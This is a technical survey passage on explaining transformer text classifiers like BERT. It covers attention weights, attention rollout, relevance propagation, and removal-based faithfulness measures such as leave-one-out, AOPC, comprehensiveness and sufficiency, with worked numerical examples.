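# Attention scores, attention rollout and relevance propagation as explanations of transformer text classifiers

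## Transformer text classifiers and token scores

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort film reviews into positive and negative, news stories by topic, or medical abstracts by disease group. Many current text classifiers are transformer encoders, neural networks that turn each word into a vector and then repeatedly update that vector with information from the other words. The best known is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

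A trained encoder returns a class and a probability without an explanation. Attribution methods try to explain the prediction by giving each token (a word or a piece of a word) a score for its part in it, which software usually shows as colour over the text. Some methods take the scores from the model's attention weights, and others calculate them by working backward through the whole network. The results often differ, and readers cannot tell from the coloured text alone which method, if any, has identified the words that the model depended on.

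Encoders are still used for text classification alongside large generative models, partly because of their quality and partly because of their cost. In November 2026 Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, called them "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing). *NeoMME* (2026) reports that in Ettin, a suite of encoders and text-generating decoders with matched shapes and training data, the encoders were stronger on classification. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, trained three encoders of the BERT family on four benchmarks and prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do the same tasks. On a four-topic news benchmark the best encoder reached a macro F1 (an accuracy measure that counts every class equally) of 94.6, against 91.4 for the best prompted model. A million requests cost roughly $6 to $10 with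 the encoders and $276 to $1,272 with the prompted models. On IMDB film reviews the prompted models did better, 96.5 to 94.8, but at a much higher price. These figures are from January 2026, and newer generative models may have changed the accuracy ranking. Encoders also have open weights, which matters for explanation because a user who reaches a model only through a company's interface usually has no access to its attention weights or internal activations.

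### From a review to a logit

Take the review "The film was not dull." BERT's tokenizer splits text into entries from a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. "Flightless" becomes *flight* and *##less*, but the words of this review are common enough to stay whole. The tokenizer then adds two special tokens, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end, which makes eight:

[CLS] the film was not dull . [SEP]

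For each token, the model adds three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the input segment it belongs to. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions of BERT, the sum is a vector of 768 numbers. For an eight-token input, the first of the 12 layers receives eight of these vectors, and the last layer outputs eight vectors of the same size.

Each layer begins with attention, which it divides among 12 heads. A head multiplies every incoming vector by three learned matrices, and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every token, each 64 numbers long. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value the head passes on. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation as

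$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops these products from growing with $d_k$. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each entry and divides each result by the sum of its row. This gives the attention matrix $A$, whose rows each contain positive shares that add up to 1. The entry $A_{ij}$, called an attention weight, is the share that token $i$'s vector takes from token $j$'s in that head.

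For example, if the input is reduced to [CLS], *dull* and [SEP], and $d_k=4$, the query of [CLS] might have dot products of 2, 4 and 6 with the three keys. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 1, 2 and 3, which softmax turns into weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The head's output for [CLS] is the sum of the three value vectors, weighted by these numbers. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every text.

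The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the vectors that came in. This addition, called the residual connection, keeps each token's old vector in the sum alongside what attention adds. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The feed-forward layer then applies two learned linear maps with a non-linear function between them. It works on each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens, but it can change a vector a great deal. A second residual connection and a second LayerNorm complete the transformer layer.

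After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the vector at the [CLS] position. The classification layer has one row of weights per class, and the dot product of that row with the [CLS] vector is the class's score, or logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If the review gets a logit of 2.2 for "positive" and −1.0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is 0.96. The [CLS] vector can be used this way because of fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples that adapts all of the model's weights to the task. Devlin and colleagues warn that without fine-tuning, the vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence.

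In the last layer, only the [CLS] row of each attention matrix can affect the logit, because the classifier discards the other seven final vectors. People who want token scores from attention therefore tend to use that row. But by then the vector at the position of *dull* has passed through eleven layers and contains information from *not* and the rest of the sentence, so a weight on that position is not a weight on *dull* alone.

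### What the attention matrix leaves out

The attention matrix covers only the softmax part of the formula. It omits the value vectors, the matrix that combines the heads, the residual connections, LayerNorm, the feed-forward layer and the classification layer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) calls it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores.

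Value vectors alone can reverse a ranking of tokens by attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) rewrites a head's output as a sum of terms $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s vector after the value and output matrices. In the small case above, if these transformed vectors have lengths 1 for [CLS], 2 for *dull* and 0.1 for [SEP], the terms have lengths 0.09, 0.49 and 0.07. *Dull* then contributes by far the most, although [SEP] has the largest weight. Pre-trained BERT-base shows much the same pattern. Across its heads, [SEP] receives large weights but has short transformed vectors, so the large weights add little to the output. The rank correlation between its weights and vector lengths is −0.69.

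The residual connection makes an even bigger difference. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens rather than from the token itself. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through pre-trained BERT-base and averaged over tokens and layers. The share from other tokens was 97.1 per cent based on attention weights alone, 85.2 per cent after counting the lengths of the transformed vectors, 22.3 per cent after adding the residual connection, and 18.8 per cent after also adding LayerNorm. They found the same trend on film reviews and sentence pairs.

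These measurements are from 2021 and used a model without fine-tuning. Vector length is only a proxy for influence, because a short vector that points in the right direction can still change a logit. The measurements also cover only the attention block. The feed-forward layer changes the mixture again, and *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extended the same kind of analysis to it.

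### Sentence pairs and long documents

Many classification tasks concern two texts. Does a passage of evidence support a claim? Does one sentence follow from another? BERT handles these by packing both texts into a single sequence:

[CLS] A [SEP] B [SEP]

The segment vectors mark which tokens belong to A and which to B. Attention runs over the whole sequence, so in every layer tokens in A attend to tokens in B and vice versa.

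The pair format also works for classifying single texts. In zero-shot classification, the user writes each class as a sentence, such as "this abstract is about heart disease". A model trained to predict whether one text entails another then picks the class whose sentence has the highest entailment probability. This requires no labelled examples of the task.

A classifier's prediction may depend on a match between two tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. One score per token can mark both occurrences as important, but showing that they matter because they correspond requires a score for the pair.

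BERT was trained on sequences of at most 512 tokens and has no learned position vectors beyond that. The [CLS] and [SEP] tokens take up two positions, leaving 510 for the text. For a longer document, the user has to cut off the end, split the text into pieces, or use a different model. Text that is cut off cannot influence the prediction, and no method can give it a score, even if a human reader would consider it important.

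Newer encoders accept longer inputs. ModernBERT takes up to 8,192 tokens and alternates layers of full attention with layers in which each token attends only to nearby tokens, a form of sparse attention. In *Polish ModernBERT*, Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026) released Polish encoders in 512-token and 8,000-token versions and tested them on long-document tasks such as sorting legal texts by topic and assessing human-rights violations. Longer inputs need much more computation because a full attention matrix grows with the square of the input length, from about 262,000 entries at 512 tokens to 67 million at 8,192.

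### Attribution scores and attribution maps

An attribution score is a number given to one input token for its part in one prediction. Each method defines that "part" differently. For a text of $n$ tokens, Sun writes the scores as a vector $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ of real numbers. An attribution map is the set of scores for one input, usually shown as colour over the text. By convention, the quantity explained is the logit of one chosen class, as in the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is the change in the prediction that would follow from intervening on the input. Most attribution methods do not compute that change.

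Three families of methods differ in how much of the model they use. Raw attention uses the attention weights of one layer, usually the [CLS] row of the last layer, averaged over heads. Attention rollout takes the attention matrices of all the layers, adds the identity matrix to each to account for the residual connection, and multiplies them together. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and distributes it backward through every layer, using the layer's weights and activations, until each input token has a share of it.

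Attention is an appealing explanation because the model already computes the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Attention is still used to explain classifiers. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) applied rollout to a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and compared it with two methods that do not rely on attention.

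In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) audited a zero-shot encoder that sorts medical abstracts into five diagnostic categories. They applied five attribution methods, including one that multiplies attention by gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes), and measured how much the methods' top 20 tokens overlapped. The overlap was high for well-defined categories and much lower for the vague general one, where the classifier also performed worst. They want explanations because a clinician may have to justify a single prediction and because the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be open to audit.

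### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model depends on, and plausibility is how well they match what people think the evidence is. A map can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a map of the example review colours *not* and *dull*. Almost anyone would accept those words as the reason for the label "positive", but the classifier might have learned that short reviews ending in a full stop tend to be positive, and might have given the same label without either word.

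In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for distinguishing an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence in the prediction.

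People's opinions of a map therefore cannot establish its faithfulness, and neither can its agreement with a rationale, the passage that human annotators marked as the reason for a label. Annotators mark what ought to decide the label, but a model can be right for other reasons, or wrong. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is not. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflected how the model reached its answer.

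Any explanation simplifies, so there will always be an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This is more useful than asking whether a method is faithful, but it requires a measure that does not depend on what looks right to people. In practice, faithfulness is still sometimes confused with plausibility. Kancharla lists faithfulness among the criteria for comparing methods, but defines it by whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction and judges it by inspection, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is a test of plausibility. A test of faithfulness has to involve the model itself, and the most common one removes tokens from the input and records how the output changes.

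## Measuring a token's influence by removing it

Removing a token is an intervention on the input. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for the text $x$, usually the logit or probability of the class it predicted, and $x'$ is the altered text, then the causal influence of the change is

$$f(x)-f(x')$$

This comparison gives an exact meaning to the claim that a token caused a prediction, but the meaning depends on the altered input $x'$, because something has to take the token's place, even if it is only the next word moving up. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that every importance score relies on such a comparison, even if it is unstated, because a token can only be important relative to an input without it.

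### What takes the word's place

In the review "The film was not dull.", there are several ways to remove *not*:

| Change | Altered text | The comparison is between *not* and |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The film was dull. | no word at all |
| Mask | The film was [MASK] dull. | a word the model cannot see |
| Pad | The film was [PAD] dull. | filler |
| Unknown | The film was [UNK] dull. | a symbol outside the vocabulary |
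| Swap | The film was never dull. | the word *never* |

Deleting *not* leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the label will probably flip. Replacing it with *never* keeps the meaning, so the label will probably stay the same, while replacing it with *very* would reverse the meaning. *Not* therefore has a large influence or almost none, depending on the change, and both results are correct.

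Deleting *not* from BERT's input also moves *dull* and everything after it up one position. These tokens then receive different position vectors, so the measured effect mixes the loss of the word with the shift. Replacing *not* with a special token avoids the shift, but BERT has learned different things about each special token. In pre-training, it learned to predict the words that [MASK] replaced. [PAD] is filler that software appends to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. The model normally ignores it, and it is out of place in the middle of a sentence. Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and either set the attention mask so that no token can attend to *not* or replace the input vector of *not* with zeros.

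Hase and colleagues measured how much the method of removal affects accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with a different training recipe) on two benchmarks, one of film-review snippets and one of sentence pairs, with ten random seeds each. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and recorded the accuracy. They removed the same tokens with every method, so any difference came from the method. The attention mask and [MASK] reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on the review snippets, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than [MASK] did. With RoBERTa, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did. A statement such as "removing this word lowers the probability by 0.2" is therefore incomplete without the method of removal.

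### One token at a time

The simplest measure is the leave-one-out effect. For token $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. A positive value means that the token supported the class and a negative value that it counted against it. The calculation needs one run of the model for the full text and one more for each token, so a document of 510 tokens takes 511 runs. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use it as the standard against which they judge cheaper methods. They remove tokens with the attention mask and measure the change in the logit.

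A word's measured influence also depends on whether it is calculated from logits or probabilities. Words in confident predictions look less influential on the probability scale, because the same change in logit changes the probability less. The earlier review had a probability of 0.96 for "positive". If removing a word lowers the logit for "positive" by 1, the probability falls only to 0.90. In a less certain prediction, with logits 0.5 apart, the same change lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38.

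### Many tokens in order

Leave-one-out effects are themselves attribution scores. To test another method's scores, researchers usually remove tokens one after another in order of score and plot the output as a deletion curve. If the scores are good, removing the most relevant tokens first should make the output drop sharply early on, and removing the least relevant first should leave it almost unchanged for as long as possible.

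Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced a summary of the first kind of curve for image classifiers. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original input and $x^{(k)}$ the input after $k$ removals, most relevant first. The area over the perturbation curve is the average drop

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

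averaged again over all inputs in the test set. Higher is better. Applied to the opposite order, least relevant first, the same formula gives a number that should be low.

A small case from Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, shows the arithmetic. Two linear models each take four features, all present, and output 1.0. Model A gives the features weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In a linear model these weights are the true contributions, so a method that returns them is perfectly faithful. The drops after each removal are:

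| Model and order | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, most relevant first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| A, least relevant first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B, most relevant first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| B, least relevant first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Model B gets better numbers in both orders because it depends on fewer features, even though the scores are perfect for both models. AOPC can therefore rank several methods on one model, but it cannot show that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. Edin and colleagues found the same problem in trained classifiers. On short restaurant and business reviews, the best AOPC that any ordering could reach was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They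 counted eleven studies in leading venues that had compared AOPC across models. They propose finding the highest and lowest AOPC that any ordering can reach for a given model and text, and rescaling the score to that range. In their tests, this often changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model.

The name AOPC also covers several calculations, so numbers from different papers can't be compared without the formulas. Edin and colleagues leave out the zero step and divide by the number of removals, as in the table. Samek and colleagues' formula would give the first row an average of 0.60 instead of 0.75. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, delete a fixed share of the words (20 per cent in their main results) and average the drop over texts instead of steps. You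 and colleagues treat a lower number as better when the most relevant tokens are removed first, which fits an average of the output itself rather than of its drop.

Chen and colleagues also report a log-odds score, which compares logarithms of probabilities. For $N$ texts it is

$$\text{Log-odds}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(\hat y\mid \tilde x_i)}{p(\hat y\mid x_i)}$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\tilde x_i$ is text $i$ without its top-scored words. Lower is better. If the probability falls from 0.96 to 0.06, the difference is 0.90 and the log ratio is −2.8. A further fall to 0.006 adds only 0.054 to the difference but another −2.3 to the log ratio, so a few texts whose probability almost vanishes can dominate the average. Chen and colleagues delete words for AOPC but replace them with padding for log-odds, so their two measures also differ in the intervention.

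### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many studies of text classifiers use a pair of measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. Let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation selects, $x\setminus r$ the text without them, and $m(\cdot)$ the probability of the originally predicted class. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

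Comprehensiveness is high if the model's confidence in its prediction drops sharply when the selected tokens are removed, which suggests that the explanation found all the evidence. Sufficiency is low if the selected tokens alone support nearly the same prediction, so lower values are better, despite the name. Either measure can be negative if the model becomes more confident after the removal.

A method that scores every token needs a cut-off to turn its scores into a set of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues take as many top-scoring tokens as human annotators mark on average in that dataset. They also average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and call these averages AOPC as well. Edin and colleagues average over every possible cut-off. Comprehensiveness then becomes the average drop when the most relevant tokens are removed first, and sufficiency the average drop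 when the least relevant are removed first.

| Measure | What is missing from the text | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | One token | None: its size is the influence |
| AOPC, most relevant first | A growing set of top tokens | Higher |
| AOPC, least relevant first | A growing set of bottom tokens | Lower |
| Log-odds | The top share of tokens | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected tokens | Higher |
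| Sufficiency | Everything except the selected tokens | Lower |

Because the raw values depend heavily on the model, DeYoung and colleagues report results for random scores alongside those for the real methods. A method that does no better than random scores has not found the evidence, whatever its raw value.

### Words that can replace each other, and words that need each other

Consider the review "An excellent film with a superb cast" and a simple classifier whose logit for "positive" is 2 if the review contains at least one of the words *excellent* and *superb*. If it contains neither, the logit is −2 and the label flips to negative. Now consider "The film is not bad" and a second classifier, whose logit is 2 if the review contains both *not* and *bad*, and −2 otherwise.

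| Words left in the text | *excellent*, *superb* | *not*, *bad* |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| First only | 2 | −2 |
| Second only | 2 | −2 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 |

In the first review, removing either word alone has an effect of 2 − 2 = 0, the same as removing *film* or *with*. Yet removing both words lowers the logit by 4 and flips the label. A map of these leave-one-out effects would show no colour, which is correct for single removals but useless as a list of the evidence. In the second review, removing either word has an effect of 4, and so does removing both, so the two individual effects add up to 8, twice the joint effect. You et al. give an example in which the model multiplies three inputs, $2\times3\times4=24$. Setting any one to zero makes the output zero, so every leave-one-out effect is 24 and their sum is 72.

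The problem extends beyond leave-one-out. Suppose that each token's score must equal the effect of removing it alone, and that a group's scores must add up to the effect of removing the whole group. For *excellent* and *superb*, the first requirement makes both scores 0, but the second makes them sum to 4. No set of scores can satisfy both requirements, as Edin and colleagues point out for the general case.

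The same examples show that an explanation can score well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, or the reverse. Differences here are in logits for simplicity. An explanation that selects only *excellent* has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because that word alone keeps the logit at 2, but it also has a comprehensiveness of 0, because *superb* is still in the text. An explanation that selects only *not* has a good comprehensiveness of 4 but a poor sufficiency, also 4. Reporting only one measure would make one of these incomplete explanations look complete.

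A score for the pair can tell the cases apart. Chen and colleagues start from the difference

$$f(\text{both})-f(\text{first})-f(\text{second})+f(\text{neither})$$

and average it over different sets of surrounding words. For *excellent* and *superb* it is 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −4, and for *not* and *bad* it is 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 4. A negative value marks words that can replace each other and a positive value words that work together. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned BERT correctly labelled a review positive, and the analysis showed the phrase *not a bad* as a unit. An older recurrent network missed the connection, treated *bad* as negative and got the label wrong.

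Deletion curves capture redundancy better than leave-one-out, because the output falls once both words are removed. But it falls early only if the ranking puts both near the top. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, therefore recalculate the scores after every removal. Once *excellent* is masked, *superb* moves to the top of the list because its leave-one-out effect rises from 0 to 4. Recalculating does not help with the first removal, when all the effects are zero and the choice is arbitrary. A beam search, which keeps several promising removal orders at once, is more likely to find the pair. For classifiers of news topics, Edin and colleagues had to keep 1,000 orders before their results were stable, compared with 5 for most other datasets. They suspect that the news classifiers depend on groups of words that must be removed together, but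 they did not test this.

### Texts unlike anything in the training data

All of these measures involve running the model on texts such as "The film [MASK] not [MASK]", which were absent from its fine-tuning data. Critics of removal tests say that the output may therefore drop because the input is unusual rather than because evidence was removed.

Hase and colleagues think this common version of the objection is not quite right, because for a single trained model, changing the tokens undoubtedly caused the drop. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and other choices unrelated to the data.

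Their example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking scores a word by comparing the classifier's output for that word with its output for [MASK] alone. But [MASK] never occurred as a training example, so nothing in the data determined its output, and every word's score depends on this arbitrary number. If one training run gives [MASK] a positive probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, a word to which both models assign 0.9 has an effect of zero in the first run and 0.8 in the second.

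The shift in input distribution is worst far along a deletion curve. Masked language models such as BERT are usually pre-trained with 12 to 15 per cent of tokens masked, while a full deletion curve goes to 100 per cent. Madsen and colleagues gave fully masked texts to RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning. The models did worse than always predicting the most common class, which would be a sensible fallback when only the length of the text is left to go on. Newer studies still face this problem, and You and colleagues list a possible distribution shift among the limitations of their 2025 results.

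How much the oddness of the altered text matters depends on the purpose. Removing a word is a valid way to measure how a deployed classifier reacts to its absence, however odd the remaining text looks. But finding out which words the classifier learned to use requires altered texts on which its output reflects its training.

### Retraining, masked training and plausible substitutes

One method, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes the gaps familiar to the model by retraining. Researchers remove the top-scored tokens from the training texts, train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy. Madsen and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, measures a new model instead of the one in use, and can leak the correct label through the pattern of gaps. Redundancy is a problem here too. If researchers remove *excellent* everywhere because it scored highly, the new model can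 learn from *superb* and stay accurate, even if the old model depended on *excellent*. To deal with this, a later version recalculates the scores after each round of removals.

A solution that takes less computation is to train the classifier on texts with gaps from the start. Hase and colleagues add to every training batch a second copy of each text, with the same label but most of its tokens removed at random. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens and nearly erased the differences between removal methods, but lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Madsen and colleagues mask tokens in half of each batch, choosing the share to mask at random between 0 and 100 per cent for each text. Across 16 datasets they found no loss of performance on complete texts, though training could take about twice as long. They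 also tested whether masked inputs were unfamiliar to the model by comparing its internal vectors for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts. The test often flagged inputs as unfamiliar after ordinary fine-tuning, but rarely after masked fine-tuning. An input that isn't flagged may still be unfamiliar.

Training with gaps changes the measurements. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the most comprehensive explanations. The best they found had an average comprehensiveness of 55.8 points with ordinary models and 31.6 with models trained on gaps. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the ordinary models' scores. That is plausible, but the scores come from two different sets of models, and this is one of eleven studies whose comparisons across models Edin and colleagues question. Some of the difference may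 come from a change in how many words the models use. Training with gaps also helps only people who can train the classifier this way before they deploy it.

The third reply is to fill each gap with plausible words. A masked language model generates substitutes for the missing token, and the researcher averages the classifier's predictions over them. The altered texts look natural, but the substitutes add new evidence. For "The film was [MASK] dull", they might include *very*, *rather* and *never*, and the average depends on how often each comes up. In the experiment with five methods of removal, this one regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method. Hase and colleagues read low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, but here it could equally come from substitutes that point to the wrong class. The approach also works best for small gaps. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and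 colleagues (2024) note in *TextFocus* that an earlier study replaced at most 20 per cent of the tokens, because the language model is meant for text that is mostly intact.

Even with perfectly natural inputs, removal tests would favour methods that work by removal. Chen and colleagues noticed that leave-one-out did surprisingly well when they removed only a few words, and suspected this was because the method and the measure use the same criterion. A beam search for the removal order that damages the prediction fastest will do well on a deletion curve almost by definition. This bias is a reason to include at least one test that doesn't involve removal.

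### Texts whose evidence is known in advance

Mariotti and colleagues build such a test by joining existing texts into mosaics. Each mosaic contains two or four texts in random order, separated by [SEP], with half from a target class and half from other classes. They use only texts that the classifier labels correctly when it sees them individually. Evidence for the target class should then lie in the target texts and evidence against it in the others, so nobody has to mark individual words.

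To score a method, they add up its positive and negative scores in each text separately and divide by the length of the text. Positive scores in target texts (TP) and negative scores in the others (TN) are correct. Positive scores in the other texts (FP) and negative scores in target texts (FN) are errors. Taking all four as sizes without a sign,

$$\text{TextFocus}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

Higher is better, and random scores give about 0.5. Suppose the positive scores add up to 0.8 and the negative scores to −0.2 in a target text of four tokens, while the corresponding sums are 0.25 and −0.75 in another text of five tokens. Then TP is 0.20, FN is 0.05, FP is 0.05 and TN is 0.15, so the result is 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78.

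As a check, Mariotti and colleagues applied one gradient-based method to 2,000 mosaics of film-review snippets. The method averaged 0.91 on a trained classifier and 0.51 on one with random weights, so the measure depends on what the model has learned. When they repeated a sentence within a mosaic, the method ranked its words in largely the same order in each position.

The test has its own weaknesses. A positive review may contain real criticism, and a method that identifies it loses points. A mosaic of reviews with opposite verdicts is also an unusual input for a classifier trained on single reviews, even though every sentence in it is natural. The test scores whole texts, so a method that highlights *the* in the right review does as well as one that highlights *superb*. Mariotti and colleagues did not test raw attention, attention rollout or LRP. Raw attention and rollout never produce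 negative scores, so their TN and FN would be zero, and the test would measure only the share of length-adjusted attention that falls on the target texts.

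## Attention weights as token scores

An attribution map has one number per token, but BERT-base produces 144 attention matrices for every text. Computing the map from these matrices requires choosing a layer, deciding how to use its 12 heads, and selecting which part of the matrix to read.

### From 144 matrices to one score

With $H$ heads in the last layer, the usual recipe for raw attention gives token $j$ the score

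$$s_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(h)}_{\mathrm{[CLS]},j}$$

*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) lists ways to turn attention weights into token scores. A user can average the heads, multiply them or select one, and can do the same with the layers. The user can then take the [CLS] row, the [CLS] column, or the mean or maximum of each column of the resulting matrix. For BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, these choices give (2 + 12) × (2 + 12) × 4 = 784 possible maps of the same prediction.

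The choice between row and column is enough to change the ranking. Take the earlier case of [CLS], *dull* and [SEP], with made-up weights for the two remaining rows:

| Attention from | to [CLS] | to *dull* | to [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| *dull* | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| [SEP] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

[SEP] has the highest weight in the [CLS] row, while *dull* has the highest in the [CLS] column, at 0.50. Ranking tokens by column mean puts *dull* last, with 0.21 against 0.23 and 0.56 for the other two tokens. One reason to prefer the [CLS] row in the last layer is that no other row in that layer can affect the logit.

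Averaging treats all heads alike, although they do not matter equally. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers switched off BERT's heads one at a time. Most heads contributed little, and those with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important.

Mylonas and colleagues let a removal test choose the recipe separately for each input. They replace each token in turn with [UNK], record how much the class probability falls, and compute

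$$\mathrm{RFT}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

for a text of $S$ tokens. Here $r_i$ is the token's rank by the size of its score, and $v_i$ is the fall in probability if the score is positive. A negative score reverses the sign of $v_i$, and a score of zero earns a penalty for any change. If three tokens cause falls of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, a map that ranks them in that order gets (0.4 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.15. A map that swaps the top two gets 0.10.

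Choosing the best map for each input raised this measure on all seven datasets. With BERT on a sentence-pair dataset, the common method of averaging all heads and layers scored 0.246, while choosing the best map scored 0.636. This increase is unsurprising because the same measure was used to choose the map. The procedure also makes attention redundant, because it calculates every token's leave-one-out effect, and using those effects directly as scores would give the highest possible RFT.

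Agreement with human rationales is a separate check, but it measures plausibility. On the five datasets with rationales, the per-input choice beat the common recipe on four. But one fixed combination per dataset beat the per-input choice on four of the five, so some of the gain on RFT came from fitting that measure. The search also gives up the speed of attention, taking 132 seconds per text on film reviews, against 0.009 for a fixed recipe. When Mylonas and colleagues counted which choices worked best on individual inputs, no single recipe dominated. Averaging the heads won 27 per cent of the time, and almost all the other wins were spread fairly evenly among single heads.

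### The argument from attention to importance

Whatever the recipe, reading a map of attention weights as an explanation takes an argument with three premises:

1. The vector at a position stands for the word at that position.
2. The larger a vector's weight, the more that vector affects the output.
3. If the model had weighted the words differently, it would have made a different prediction.

If all three hold, the words with the largest weights are the ones responsible for the prediction.

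The best-known experiments on this argument date from 2019 and mainly used recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network processes a text word by word, carrying information forward from each word to the next. The usual version, a BiLSTM, does this in both directions, so the vector at each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, and the weighted average goes to the classification layer. This is an easier case for attention than BERT is, because there is only one set of weights, directly before the output.

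### Whether a position stands for its word

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared word rankings by attention with those by gradient and leave-one-out effect. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On seven classification datasets, the average correlation between BiLSTM attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and the correlation with leave-one-out effects from 0.05 to 0.44. A τ of 0.4 means two rankings put about 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

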